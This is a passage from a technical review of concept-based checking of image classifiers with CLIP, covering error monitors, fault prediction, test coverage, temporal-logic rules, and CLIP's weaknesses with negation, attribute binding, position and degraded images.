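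Whichever figures are right, about nine in ten alarms would be false, because errors are rare. In 1,000 new photographs, the ResNet18 would misclassify about 33. Based on the class averages, the monitor would flag 24 of these errors and about 270 correct answers. Based on the reported totals, it would flag 5 errors and 47 correct answers.

Raising an alarm whenever CLIP and the ResNet18 disagree would be much simpler and would do better on this dataset. CLIP misclassifies about 60 of the test photographs, including 18 that the ResNet18 also gets wrong, so this alarm would catch at least 145 of the ResNet18's 163 errors, with only about 42 false alarms. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP could serve as a detector but consider it too computationally heavy to run alongside the classifier, whereas their monitor needs only the alignment map and the stored heatmaps.

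That objection depends on the hardware. On a server with a graphics processor, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that CLIP took 4 seconds to process 10,000 small CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet18 took 3.5 seconds. On 50,000 ImageNet pictures, CLIP took 36 seconds and a ResNet101 took 105. The extra load could still matter in a small vehicle. Comparing answers also helps only where CLIP is accurate, and Hu and colleagues note that their version of CLIP performs poorly when brightness changes.

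### Predicting which images will fail

Alarms with many false positives can still be useful before deployment. An engineer may have thousands of new images but be able to pay people to label only a few hundred. A score that ranks likely errors near the top reduces the labelling needed to find them, even if many of the selected images turn out to be classified correctly.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, build such a score partly from concepts. They take candidate concepts from Visual Genome, a large collection of images with annotated objects, attributes and relationships, so no expert has to choose the vocabulary. CLIP assigns to each of the classifier's training images the ten concepts that score highest on it. Each concept then receives a concept failure ratio:

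$$CFR(con) = \frac{\text{misclassified training images with the concept}}{\text{all training images with the concept}}.$$

If "snow" were among the top ten concepts of 400 training images and the classifier got 60 of those images wrong, the ratio for "snow" would be 0.15. For a new image, the method uses an alignment map and CLIP's text embeddings to find the top ten concepts, then enters their ratios into a logistic regression, a model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum. The regression also uses the classifier's predicted class, its class scores and probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, and a measure of whether the nearest training images are labeled with the predicted class.

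This needs one number per concept, whereas the number of cells in a heatmap grows with the square of the number of concepts, reaching a million for 1,000 concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues argue that this makes Hu's method impractical for datasets such as ImageNet.

They compared CAFD with five other methods. Three use only the classifier's output probabilities. One of these, DeepGini, computes $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but 0.5 for two equal probabilities. The fourth method, DATIS, uses the labels of the nearest training images. The fifth, RTS, combines uncertainty with variety.

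The evaluation counts distinct faults instead of individual errors, because a classifier may get a hundred images wrong for the same reason. An earlier method groups similar misclassified images into clusters, and each cluster counts as one fault. The fault detection rate is the number of faults found, divided by the number of images selected or the total number of faults, whichever is smaller.

| Classifier and images | CAFD, 1% selected | Best other method | CAFD, 10% selected | Best other method |
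|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| ResNet101, ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

CAFD had the highest rate in all 18 combinations of dataset and budget. The reported average improvement of 18.3% is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that CAFD closes. For CIFAR-10 with 1% selected, the rate rises from 0.68 to 0.75, which closes 22% of the gap and means that 100 labelled images reveal 75 faults instead of 68. Across all 18 combinations, the average gain over the best other method is about 5 percentage points.

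It is unclear how much of this comes from the concepts. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues rank the inputs' influence by the size of their regression coefficients, and the concept and distance inputs rank highest. But a coefficient's size also depends on the units of its input. If they did not first put the inputs on a common scale, an input with small values, such as a failure ratio, would need a large coefficient to have much effect.

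The regression is also trained on the same images used to calculate the failure ratios. If a concept appears in only one training image, its ratio is 1 if the classifier got that image wrong and 0 if it got it right. The ratio then reveals the answer the regression is supposed to predict, so it can look more useful in training than it will be on new images. This does not affect the gains on the test sets, but those gains come from all the inputs combined. Running CAFD without the failure ratios would show what the concepts contribute.

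Some of the concepts may also just identify the class. Visual Genome includes object names, and the failure ratio of "kitten" is probably close to the classifier's error rate on cats.

### Choosing varied images for retraining

An earlier study by Abbasishahkoo and colleagues shows more clearly what is gained by using concepts as well as uncertainty, though for a different task. The study aims to choose images for people to label so that further training on them improves the classifier as much as possible. Choosing only the images the classifier is least certain about tends to select many similar ones.

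The method measures variety with the entropy of the concepts in a set. Each image again contributes its ten best concepts. If $p_j$ is the share of concept $j$ among all of these, the concept-based diversity is

$$CBD = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

which is highest when all concepts are equally common. As a simplified example, suppose each image contributes one concept and a set has three images with "wheels" and one with "ears". Its diversity is 0.81. Another "ears" image would raise it to 0.97, while another "wheels" image would lower it to 0.72.

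The program starts from a list of images ordered by uncertainty and uses the first tenth of the labelling budget on the images at the top. It then moves down the list, accepting an image only if it makes the set more diverse, until the budget is used up.

The researchers evaluate a selection by training the classifier further on it and measuring the gain in accuracy on other images, as a percentage of the gain from training on all the candidates. The table shows averages over the five or six budgets they report for each dataset.

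| Images | Uncertainty and concepts | Uncertainty only | Concepts only | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79% | 55% | 36% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52% | 29% | 24% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 16% | 15% | 33% |

Adding concepts to uncertainty raised the result by 22 to 24 percentage points on every dataset, although concepts alone did worse than uncertainty alone. The combination also beat every other method at every budget.

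The benefit varies a lot with the budget. On CIFAR-10 with 5% selected, uncertainty alone achieved 72.6% of the possible gain, almost the same as the combination's 73.2%. With 20% selected, uncertainty alone achieved only 47.2%, although the classifier had more labelled images to learn from. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues attribute such drops to forgetting, in which new training makes a network misclassify images it previously classified correctly. They averaged each result over five training runs.

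The experiment shows that variety helps, but not that it has to be variety in nameable concepts. An established measure of variety, which compares the images' embeddings without using words, gives closely correlated scores. Two of the other methods combine variety of this kind with uncertainty, but they also search for images differently. Running the new selection procedure with the older measure would separate the effect of the concepts from that of the procedure. The concept measure does have an advantage in speed. For the largest ImageNet selection, the new method took 154 seconds, while DeepGD, which uses the older measure, took about 65 hours.

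### Which situations does a test set cover?

Concept scores can also help engineers look for gaps in a collection of test images. Mavridou and colleagues propose this as part of SemaLens, their planned set of tools for perception systems. The engineer lists features that matter in operation, such as fog, night or obstacles. An image covers a feature if its CLIP score for that feature is above a threshold the engineer sets, and the tool measures how well the collection covers each feature. The tool can use CLIP's image embeddings or, through an alignment map, the embeddings of the network under test.

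The paper is a self-described "research idea paper" and doesn't evaluate the coverage measure. The measure would have the usual problems of fixed thresholds. Crowded pictures get lower scores, so a busy street might not count as covering "pedestrian" even if several pedestrians are visible. Coverage only helps an engineer find situations that the tests have missed, and doesn't show whether the classifier handles a situation correctly.

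### Rules about a sequence of images

SemaLens would also check rules about time, which Con_spec cannot express. In its example, once an experimental NASA rover is travelling along a designated path, it must keep moving and eventually reach a traffic cone. A language model first rewrites this requirement in a restricted form of English, producing several versions because the original is ambiguous. An engineer then rules out the wrong ones by accepting or rejecting example scenarios.

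Another program then translates the chosen version into temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A simplified version of the rover's rule is

$$\Box\,(on\_path \Rightarrow \Diamond\, cone\_encounter),$$

where $\Box$ means "at every moment" and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". A program can turn such a formula into an automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state according to each new image. This simplified rule needs only two states, "satisfied" and "waiting for the cone". An image with the rover on the path and no cone puts the machine into the waiting state, and an image with the cone returns it to "satisfied".

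CLIP supplies the truth values of $on\_path$ and $cone\_encounter$ by comparing each image with one caption for each value. In Mavridou and colleagues' example, the monitor returns "true" from the third image onward.

A predicate counts as true when its similarity score is above 0.4, but Mavridou and colleagues do not say which score they use. If it is the raw cosine, both predicates would almost always be false, because CLIP's cosines usually range from 0.1 to 0.4. The score may instead be a share between 0 and 1, which CLIP users often calculate by multiplying the cosines by 100 and applying the exponential function from the training penalty.

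If the two captions compete for such a share, their scores add up to 1, so at least one predicate is true for every image, even a picture of an empty office. Both can be true only if the raw cosines differ by less than about 0.004, so an image of a cone on the path would usually satisfy just one of them. Comparing each caption with its own opposite, such as "a photo without a traffic cone", would avoid both problems if CLIP handles the word "without" correctly.

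The rover's rule sets no deadline for reaching the cone, so no monitor can prove from a finite sequence of images that the rover will never arrive. If the rover gets stuck, the automaton stays in its waiting state, as it would if the rover were still on its way. An engineer who wants an alarm would have to add a time limit, such as reaching the cone within 300 images.

CLIP can also detect a cone that isn't there. Suppose the monitor treats the first detected cone as the end of the journey, and CLIP wrongly detects a cone in 1% of images, independently. Over 300 images, the chance of at least one false arrival is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Requiring several detections in a row would help, but consecutive images look alike, so CLIP may well repeat the same mistake. Even a correct detection shows only that a cone is in view, while the requirement is that the rover reaches it.

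## Which rules does CLIP misread?

CLIP does not handle the word "without" correctly, so the rover's monitor could not rely on a caption such as "a photo without a traffic cone". CLIP also has trouble with other ordinary requirements, such as which colour belongs to which object, where things are and how many there are. A rule's author can avoid some of these problems by moving words such as "not" and "and" out of the caption and into the logic, but others remain however the author writes the rule.

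### "No wheels"

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a collection of 79,000 test cases. In one task, the model has to pick the correct description of an image from four. Each description follows one of three patterns: "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" or "This image includes A but not B". For B, the researchers chose objects that are missing from the image but often appear alongside the objects in it. A language model then reworded the descriptions to make them more varied.

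On photographs from COCO, the original CLIP scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. This was the best result of the five CLIP models tested. Larger models, with up to seven times as many parameters, did no better, and neither did SigLIP.

These averages hide a large difference between the patterns. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested the original CLIP on the same questions and grouped the results by the type of correct answer. VOC2007 is another collection of everyday photographs.

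| The correct answer mentions | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
| only objects in the picture | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| one object in the picture and one missing from it | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| only missing objects | 6.8% | 3.3% |

The results in the last row are far below chance, so CLIP must be making the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the picture shows a car and no dog. A program that ignored the word "not" would always choose the wrong answer, "This image does not include a car", over the correct one, "This image does not include a dog", because the picture shows a car. Alhamoud and colleagues found further evidence that CLIP ignores negation when they embedded 24 positive and 24 negated sentences about each object and the embeddings of the two groups overlapped. They suspect that the training captions contained too few explicit negations.

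CLIP's vectors for "no wheels" and "wheels" are nearly the same, so pictures that clearly show wheels tend to score high on the concept "no wheels." The result of the predicate "no wheels" > "wheels" therefore depends on incidental details of wording. This similarity may also explain why Lu and colleagues gained so little accuracy from adding captions such as "This is a photo without eyeglasses."

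The rule writer can use $\neg(wheels > ears)$ instead. CLIP then scores two positive captions, and the computer applies "not" exactly to the comparison. But this formula only ranks the two concepts. A rule about actual absence, such as a construction site without barriers, needs a cut-off score or a positive phrase for the same state. "An empty road" is probably a safer caption than "a road with no cars".

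### Taking "not" out of the caption

Pokhrel and colleagues tested how much CLIP improves when a program handles negation separately. A small text network splits a caption such as "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". CLIP scores the picture against "a kitchen". The program lowers this score if the evidence for a toaster is above a reference value $c$, and raises it if the evidence is below $c$.

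If nothing positive remains, as in "no toaster", the score is

$$2c - e,$$

where $e$ is the evidence for a toaster. With invented values, if $c$ is 0.22, evidence of 0.28 gives "no toaster" a score of 0.16, while evidence of 0.18 gives it 0.26. The researchers estimated $c$ from a separate collection of images in which an object detector had marked what was present.

This raised the original CLIP's accuracy on COCO from 39.3% to 70.3%. A second version compares the evidence for each object with the average for all objects mentioned in the four answers, then rescales the results. It reached 78.7%, and accuracy on questions whose correct answer mentions only missing objects rose from 6.8% to 84.5%. Replacing $c$ with the average, without the rescaling, gave 73.5%. So comparing concepts with each other worked somewhat better than comparing them with a fixed value, which is encouraging for Con_spec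 because its predicates are also comparisons between concepts.

A drawback of the comparison is that its result depends on which other answers are on the list. When the researchers offered six or eight answers instead of four, accuracy fell by about 9 to 16 percentage points, though longer lists also make the questions harder.

Much of the gain on mixed captions came from deleting the negated words. In a step-by-step test, this raised accuracy on mixed-caption questions from 45.2% to 73.8%, before the program made any use of the missing object. Someone writing a rule can delete the negated words by hand.

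The method does not yet cover "no wheels" because, for captions that contain only a negation, it recognises only the 80 object categories of COCO, and wheels are not one of them. Weak evidence for an object can also mean that the object is small or hidden rather than absent. Other kinds of negation need more than evidence about which objects are present. For "a fruit not in a bowl", finding a bowl in the picture does not establish where the fruit is.

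### Which colour belongs to which object?

"A red car and a blue truck" contains the same words as "a blue car and a red truck". To tell them apart, a model has to connect each attribute to the right object, which researchers call binding.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested models on ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. The model has to pick the true caption for an image over captions with altered attributes, relations or word order. There are two captions per image for attributes and relations and five for word order, so guessing gives 50% and 20% accuracy. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023), which describes this format, reports that common models usually do better than chance but far from satisfactorily. Yuksekgonul and colleagues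 found that the models often behave like "bags of words", responding to which words a caption contains and hardly at all to how they are arranged. They suggest this is because a model in training rarely needs more than the words to find an image's caption in a large batch.

Each test in Winoground, another benchmark from 2022, has two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Under the strictest scoring, a model passes a test only if both matching pairs score higher than both mismatched pairs. Random scores would rank the two matching pairs highest one time in six, so chance is 16.7%.

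*CompoSET* (2026) compares recent encoders on several tests of this kind. The last column gives the best result among the three sizes of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP.

| Test | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, word order | 16.7% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Color Swap, exchanged colours | 16.7% | 8.7% | 44.3% |
| What's Up, positions | 16.7% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| SugarCrepe, altered captions | 50% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
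| SugarCrepe++, altered and reworded captions | 50% | 65.5% | 75.8% |

A Winoground score below chance has a different explanation from the 3% for negation. Suppose one caption scores 0.02 higher than the other on both images because of its wording, and a correct match adds only 0.01. The first caption then scores higher on both images, so the model fails the item even though a correct match does raise the score. The low scores therefore suggest that word order affects the score less than incidental features of the particular phrases and images do.

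SigLIP 2 is much better at matching colours to objects. Even its smallest version reached 34.7% on Color Swap, and the best result came from a version that takes images 384 pixels wide. Higher resolution also helped in *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), where the 336-pixel version of a CLIP model scored higher than the 224-pixel version on a measure of binding on every dataset, though sometimes by less than one percentage point.

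CLIP's poor binding of attributes to objects affects rules such as "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". If the rule uses "a red octagon" as one concept, CLIP may give a high score to a scene with a blue octagon and a red circle. Splitting the phrase doesn't help, because the only variable in the rule $(red > blue) \wedge (octagonal > circular)$ is the whole image, so the rule cannot require the same object to be both red and octagonal. The practical remedy is to cut out each object and evaluate the rule on it alone. Binding is less of a concern in RIVAL10, where most photographs show one main object.

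CLIP's embeddings may contain more information about binding than its scores reflect. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found that the image and text encoders both record which attribute belongs to which object, but in ways that don't match. A linear transformation of the text embeddings improved the match on both artificial and real images. This repair would suit Con_spec because it replaces each concept vector with another fixed vector, so a proof remains a linear program.

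### "Wheels and metallic" in one caption

Mangal and colleagues suggest defining combined concepts such as "wheels and metallic", with the "and" inside the caption. This would make the formulas shorter, and they plan to explore it.

To see what could go wrong, suppose the text encoder treats the caption as a bag of words and averages the directions for "wheels" and "metallic". The combined score is then the average of the two separate scores divided by $R$, the length of the averaged vector, as in the earlier calculation for caption templates. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, $R$ is about 0.95. The table shows three invented photographs, and "ears" scores 0.22 on each.

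| "Wheels" | "Metallic" | Combined caption | Combined > ears | Both > ears | At least one > ears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.253 | true | false | true |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.211 | false | false | true |
| 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.221 | true | false | false |

In the first row, a high score for wheels makes up for a low score for metallic, so the combined concept doesn't behave like "and". In the second row, it doesn't behave like "or" either. In the third row, the combined caption scores higher than "ears" although neither of its parts does, because averaging shortens the vector and dividing by $R$ raises the score.

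CLIP's text encoder does not average words exactly, and nobody seems to have measured combined captions on RIVAL10. NegBench's results are somewhat encouraging, since CLIP does fairly well on correct descriptions that list one or two visible objects. But the logic already computes "and" without error. Using a combined caption saves one linear program, which takes a few seconds, and makes the rule depend on how CLIP embeds a longer phrase. Combined captions would be more useful for phrases the logic can't express, such as "metallic wheels", but these require binding the adjective to the right object, which CLIP does poorly. If the caption contains a negation, as in "wheels but no ears", pictures that show ears will probably score higher.

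### Position, number and shape

In the comparison above, the models do worst on spatial relations. On What's Up, the best SigLIP 2 model reached 4.2%, a quarter of the chance level. Requirements for vehicles often depend on position, because a vehicle should respond differently to a pedestrian on the pavement and a pedestrian in front of the car. A caption such as "a pedestrian in front of the car" is unlikely to distinguish the two cases.

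Con_spec cannot express positions by itself. An engineer could check for a pedestrian only in the part of the image that shows the road ahead, or use an object detector and compare the coordinates of the objects it finds. Either way, ordinary arithmetic determines the position, and CLIP at most has to recognise the object.

There is less evidence on counting. Radford and colleagues (2021) found CLIP quite weak at it, and *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) lists miscounting as a known failure of newer models that generate text. Someone writing a rule that needs a count should use an object detector to get it. Counting rules are also easy to get wrong even when the count is accurate. For example, most trucks have at least four wheels, but a photograph from the side may show only two.

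Dankworth and colleagues do not test their objection about words for similar shapes, such as "circle" and "octagon". It is plausible, though, because CLIP does poorly on German traffic signs and *Grad-ECLIP* found that CLIP has limited knowledge of shape.

The geometry also shows why similar words cause trouble. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two concept vectors, both of length 1. On an image embedding $x$ of length 1, "octagonal" leads "circular" by

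$$x \cdot (a - b) = \lVert a - b\rVert \cos(x, a-b), \qquad \lVert a-b\rVert = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(a,b)}.$$

If the two texts have a cosine similarity of 0.6, $\lVert a-b\rVert$ is 0.89. At 0.95 it is 0.32, so one text can lead the other by only about a third as much on the same picture. The shift caused by rewording a caption doesn't shrink in the same way, so rewording can more easily change which text scores higher.

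Savietto and colleagues found a related pattern in three generative models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3. They used the models' internal values to compute a vector for each colour and each combination of colour and shape. The more similar two vectors were, the more errors the models made in tasks with several objects, or the less confident they were. This supports the objection only indirectly, because the vectors come from images and from a different kind of model.

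Comparing against a less similar concept doesn't solve the problem. The predicate $octagonal > hairy$ is easy to satisfy, but it probably holds for round signs too, so it can't separate a stop sign from a speed limit sign. The rule has to compare "octagonal" with "circular". The rule's author should measure how often $octagonal > circular$ holds on photographs of both kinds of sign, or train a detector on labelled images, as Dankworth and colleagues did.

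### Words painted on the truck

Text in a picture can influence CLIP as much as the objects do. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. This may happen because CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, where the writing in a picture often repeats the caption.

If a chicken restaurant's delivery truck has "WINGS" in large letters on its side and CLIP responds to the word, the truck rule $wheels > wings$ may fail even though the truck has wheels and no wings. Trucks are especially at risk of this error because they are the only RIVAL10 class in which more than 70% of the training photographs show text.

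This problem differs from the poor results that Mangal and colleagues found for predicates such as $text > horns$, which concern whether CLIP gives the concept "text" a high score. CLIP could respond strongly to the words on a sign and still give "text" a low score.

Rewording the rule won't help, because the writing affects the image embedding. The author can instead paint over the writing in the test images and count how many predicates change their truth value. Scores from the ResNet18's mapped embeddings may be less affected, since it was trained on class labels and had no captions to learn words from. This is easy to test with the same images.

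### Dark, blurred and partly hidden scenes

Hu and colleagues report that their version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under changes in brightness. It classified 98.79% of unchanged RIVAL10 images correctly. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

The 14.8% is hard to interpret because Hu and colleagues do not describe how they changed the brightness. "Robust accuracy" often means the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change a test can find within set limits. If those limits allow almost black images, a low figure would be unsurprising, and accuracy on ordinary photographs taken at dusk could be much higher.

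Hu and colleagues conclude that their method works only for images CLIP classifies correctly and for changes CLIP can withstand. This limit applies most directly to finding faults, where CLIP's answer is the reference. Their run-time monitor uses only the mapped embedding from the ResNet18, so CLIP's image encoder never processes a dark picture. But the alignment map was fitted to normal photographs, and nobody knows how accurate it is on dark ones.

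Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, describe a more systematic test on street scenes from Cityscapes, a driving dataset. They applied three kinds of damage at three levels each:

- **Motion blur**, with blur lengths of 7, 15 and 25 pixels.
- **Low light**, with added noise. At the strongest level, the formula $v^3$ would turn a medium grey of 0.5 into 0.125.
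- **Occlusion**, with a rectangle that covers about 8%, 15% or 25% of the picture.

Cheng and Li had CLIP and SigLIP select the objects most likely to be in each scene, while Qwen2-VL, a generative model, answered in words. They report that the models named objects that were not there, missed pedestrians and traffic signs, and judged inconsistently whether it was safe to proceed.

They stress that these failures appeared even though the damage caused only moderate losses for a network that labels every pixel by object type. Their figures for low light don't fit that description well. The network's score fell from 77 on clean images to 73, 48 and 26 at the three levels, and only the first drop is moderate. The measure for CLIP and SigLIP is also harsh, because a program that always selects a fixed number of objects must name some that are absent whenever the scene contains fewer.

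If both scores drop equally, their order doesn't change. But in a very dark picture, the scores may depend mainly on each phrase's average score, and their order is then weak evidence about the scene. A rule's author can apply the same kinds of damage to the test images and compute the probability that the rule is satisfied at each level of damage.

Unlike most concepts, brightness can be defined in pixels. The condition "the average pixel value is at least 60" is exact and can be checked without a neural network. An author can use it to exclude dark pictures from the input scope, and a monitor can apply the same limit while the classifier runs.

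### Medical images

CLIP learned mostly from everyday web pictures, so it may not represent medical terms well. Alhamoud and colleagues tested two specialised medical models on chest X-rays and found that they also misread negation. They used two questions, each with two possible answers. The control question asked whether an image shows lung opacity (an unusually white area in the lung) or atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The other asked whether the image shows lung opacity or does not show it.

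Guessing gives 50% accuracy on both questions. Accuracy dropped from the control question to the question with "not" by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. CONCH was developed for pathology, the study of tissue samples, so chest X-rays are outside its speciality, but both questions use X-rays, so this alone doesn't explain its drop.

A rule for radiology should therefore avoid "no lung opacity" as a concept. "Clear lungs" may work better, but this needs testing on labelled X-rays. It is also harder in radiology to tell whether the model represents a concept well. People can easily think of orderings that should hold on RIVAL10 and notice when they fail, but in a specialist field an expert has to write the expected orderings and judge whether a failure comes from the model or the rule.

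### What repairs fix and what they cost

One repair is to train CLIP further on hard negatives, which are captions that resemble the true one but are wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this in 2022 for attributes and word order. Their model, NegCLIP, scored 28.6% on the COCO questions about negation, compared with 39.2% for the original CLIP. Another model, ConCLIP, was trained specifically on negation, but it places nearly all negated captions at the same point, so it can't tell "no dog" from "no car". In the comparison by Pokhrel and colleagues, it scored 15.6% on COCO questions with a positive correct answer, while the original CLIP scored 70.0%.

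Alhamoud and colleagues tried broader training data, with tens of millions of new captions. The table shows the effect on the original CLIP. The first two results are the share of COCO captions for which the correct image ranked in the top five.

| Further training | Ordinary captions | Captions with negation | Four-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
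| Captions with negation | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Captions with negation and four-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Finding images for negated captions improved from 48.0% to 57.8%, and about two thirds of that improvement also came from training on ordinary captions. Adding four-choice questions to the training improved the answers to such questions but undid most of the improvement in finding images. The best score on these questions, 54.4%, is well below the 78.7% that Pokhrel and colleagues reached without retraining CLIP, though their method took about 42 milliseconds per question instead of 9.

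Retraining CLIP on negation isn't worthwhile for Con_spec, because the logic already handles "not". Retraining would also change the embeddings, so an engineer would have to refit the alignment map and recompute every satisfaction probability. Fixing CLIP's errors with binding and position would be more useful, since the logic can't correct those.

Progress on these is uneven. *Beyond Image-Text Pairs* (2026) trained SigLIP to match changes in an image with the corresponding changes in its caption. One model's score on Winoground's strictest measure rose from 3.75% to 7.25%, still less than half of what random guessing would score. *CompoSET* measured scores of about 9% to 16% for what appears to be the same model before any such training, so changing the test procedure can shift the score by more than the training did.

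*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) improved SigLIP using only ordinary captions, and reports good results on SugarCrepe++ without a loss in zero-shot classification. It describes the original SugarCrepe as "hackable", meaning that a model can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. It also reports that a rival method, CLIC, did well at matching images and captions but poorly on text-only tasks. A user of Con_spec should check results on both kinds of task, because every concept vector comes from the text encoder.

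Switching to SigLIP 2 helps with colours, but hardly with positions and not at all with negation. Pokhrel and colleagues found that a large SigLIP 2 model scored 25.1% on the COCO questions, which is chance level. With their scoring method, the same model reached 84.8%, so using a better encoder and handling "not" separately work well together.

A larger change would replace CLIP with a generative vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and replies in words. An engineer could ask "Does this truck have visible wheels?" and use the answer as the concept score. Con_spec allows this, and the answer could also indicate that a concept is absent.

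*Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* takes this approach. A generative model describes the concepts in a picture, and a small program extracts them from the description and predicts the class. After further training, the system predicted concepts and classes about as accurately as other concept-based classifiers.

Generative models can still misread questions. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn existing questions about images into 7,379 negated questions, each with two possible answers. All 20 models tested did substantially worse on the negated questions than on the originals. Within a family of models, performance first fell and then rose as model size increased. The problem may be smaller in newer models, but an engineer can avoid it by asking only positive questions and handling "not" in the logic. The models that Savietto and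 colleagues studied also confused which colour belonged to which shape.

The main drawback of a generative model is that a rule no longer reduces to a linear program. The model computes its answer through many further layers, and no simple formula connects that answer to the ResNet18's embedding. A generative model is also slower, because checking 18 concepts on RIVAL10's 5,000 test images takes 90,000 separate questions, while CLIP needs to process each image only once.

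## Does passing a concept check show that the classifier uses the concept?

Suppose we have avoided all these misreadings, and $predict(truck) \Rightarrow wheels > ears$ holds on every test photograph. According to Mangal and colleagues, the classifier then predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons. In their proofs, they likewise take a smaller worst-case violation as a sign that the classifier decides for the right reasons. But the rule can also hold for a classifier whose answers don't depend on wheels at all.

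### Presence, readability and use

A concept is present if the picture shows it, which a person can usually tell by looking. It is readable if a simple formula, such as a weighted sum, recovers it from the classifier's embedding. The classifier uses the concept if its class score would change if the concept changed and everything else in the picture stayed the same.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for the amount of road in the picture and one for the amount of wheel, and the head computes its truck score from the first number alone. Wheels can be read from the embedding, but the classifier does not use them. If every truck in the test set stands on a road and shows its wheels, the rule still passes on every image.

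A classifier can also use a concept that its embedding does not encode. An encoder might use wheels to recognise trucks in an early layer, then produce an embedding that encodes only "truck". The prediction would depend on wheels, but the embedding would not record whether a particular truck's wheels are visible.

A concept check that uses CLIP's own scores tests whether the concept is present in the picture, to the extent that those scores are accurate. A check that uses an alignment map is meant to test whether the concept can be read from the classifier's features. Neither check tests whether the classifier uses the concept, because neither compares a picture with a changed version of the same picture.

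### An embedding that contains only the class

Even readability doesn't follow from a satisfied rule. The reason is an argument, not an experimental finding.

Suppose an encoder gives every picture that it takes for a truck exactly the same embedding, and does likewise for the nine other classes. The alignment map can then send all these trucks to only one vector in CLIP's space. Least squares picks the vector with the smallest average squared distance to the trucks' CLIP embeddings $g_1, \dots, g_n$, which is their average $\mu$. (With ten embeddings to place and 512 numbers in each, the map can choose all ten targets freely, barring coincidences.) If $u$ is again the difference between the "wheels" and "ears" directions, then

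$$u \cdot \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot g_i .$$

So the mapped lead of "wheels" is the average of CLIP's leads, and it is the same for every truck. Here are five invented trucks:

| Truck | CLIP's own lead of "wheels" over "ears" | Lead after the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.024 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.024 |
| Share that satisfy the rule | 60% | 100% |

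The classifier passes the concept check on all five trucks, and CLIP's own scores pass on only three, even though nothing in the embedding detects wheels. The result would be the same whether the encoder recognised the trucks by their wheels, the road or a photographer's watermark. A proof would also succeed, because the box around these truck embeddings contains a single point.

The ResNet18's embedding encodes more than the predicted class, since Hu and colleagues found predicates that held on some correctly classified trucks and failed on others. If it encoded only the class, each predicate would hold for all the pictures that the network calls trucks or for none of them. But the variation among trucks could come from backgrounds or camera angles, and a high satisfaction probability doesn't measure how much of it comes from wheels.

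An engineer can test this argument by randomly swapping the CLIP embeddings among the pictures of each class before fitting the map, so that each truck's ResNet18 embedding is paired with the CLIP embedding of another truck. The map can still learn what trucks are like on average, but nothing about individual trucks. If the satisfaction probabilities on the test images hardly change, the original probabilities were not evidence that the network detects wheels in particular pictures. The experiment needs only one more least-squares fit and no labels beyond the classes.

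### Tests that separate the cases

Pictures that break the usual pairing of class and concept directly test readability. The comparison suggested earlier for trucks with and without writing would also work for wheels, using the mapped scores. Fewer than 30% of the training photographs of trucks have no visible wheels, and many of these may be close-ups or front views, which could affect the scores in other ways.

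In realistic images, only stop signs are octagonal and only stop signs show the word "STOP", so a detector for one could actually be detecting the other. Dankworth and colleagues avoided this problem by generating their 7,227 images. They combined the shapes, colours and symbols of traffic signs at random, on random backgrounds, so the images include a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign.

Covering part of a picture can test both whether a concept is readable and whether the classifier uses it. A program can use RIVAL10's outlines to hide a truck's wheels. The engineer then records how much the lead of "wheels" and the classifier's truck score change, and compares both changes with those from hiding an equally large area elsewhere on the truck.

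| After hiding the wheels | Truck score falls | Truck score stays |
|---|---|---|
| **"Wheels" lead falls** | Wheels are readable and used | Wheels are readable, with no sign of use |
| **"Wheels" lead stays** | Wheels are used, but the score named "wheels" doesn't measure them | No sign of either |

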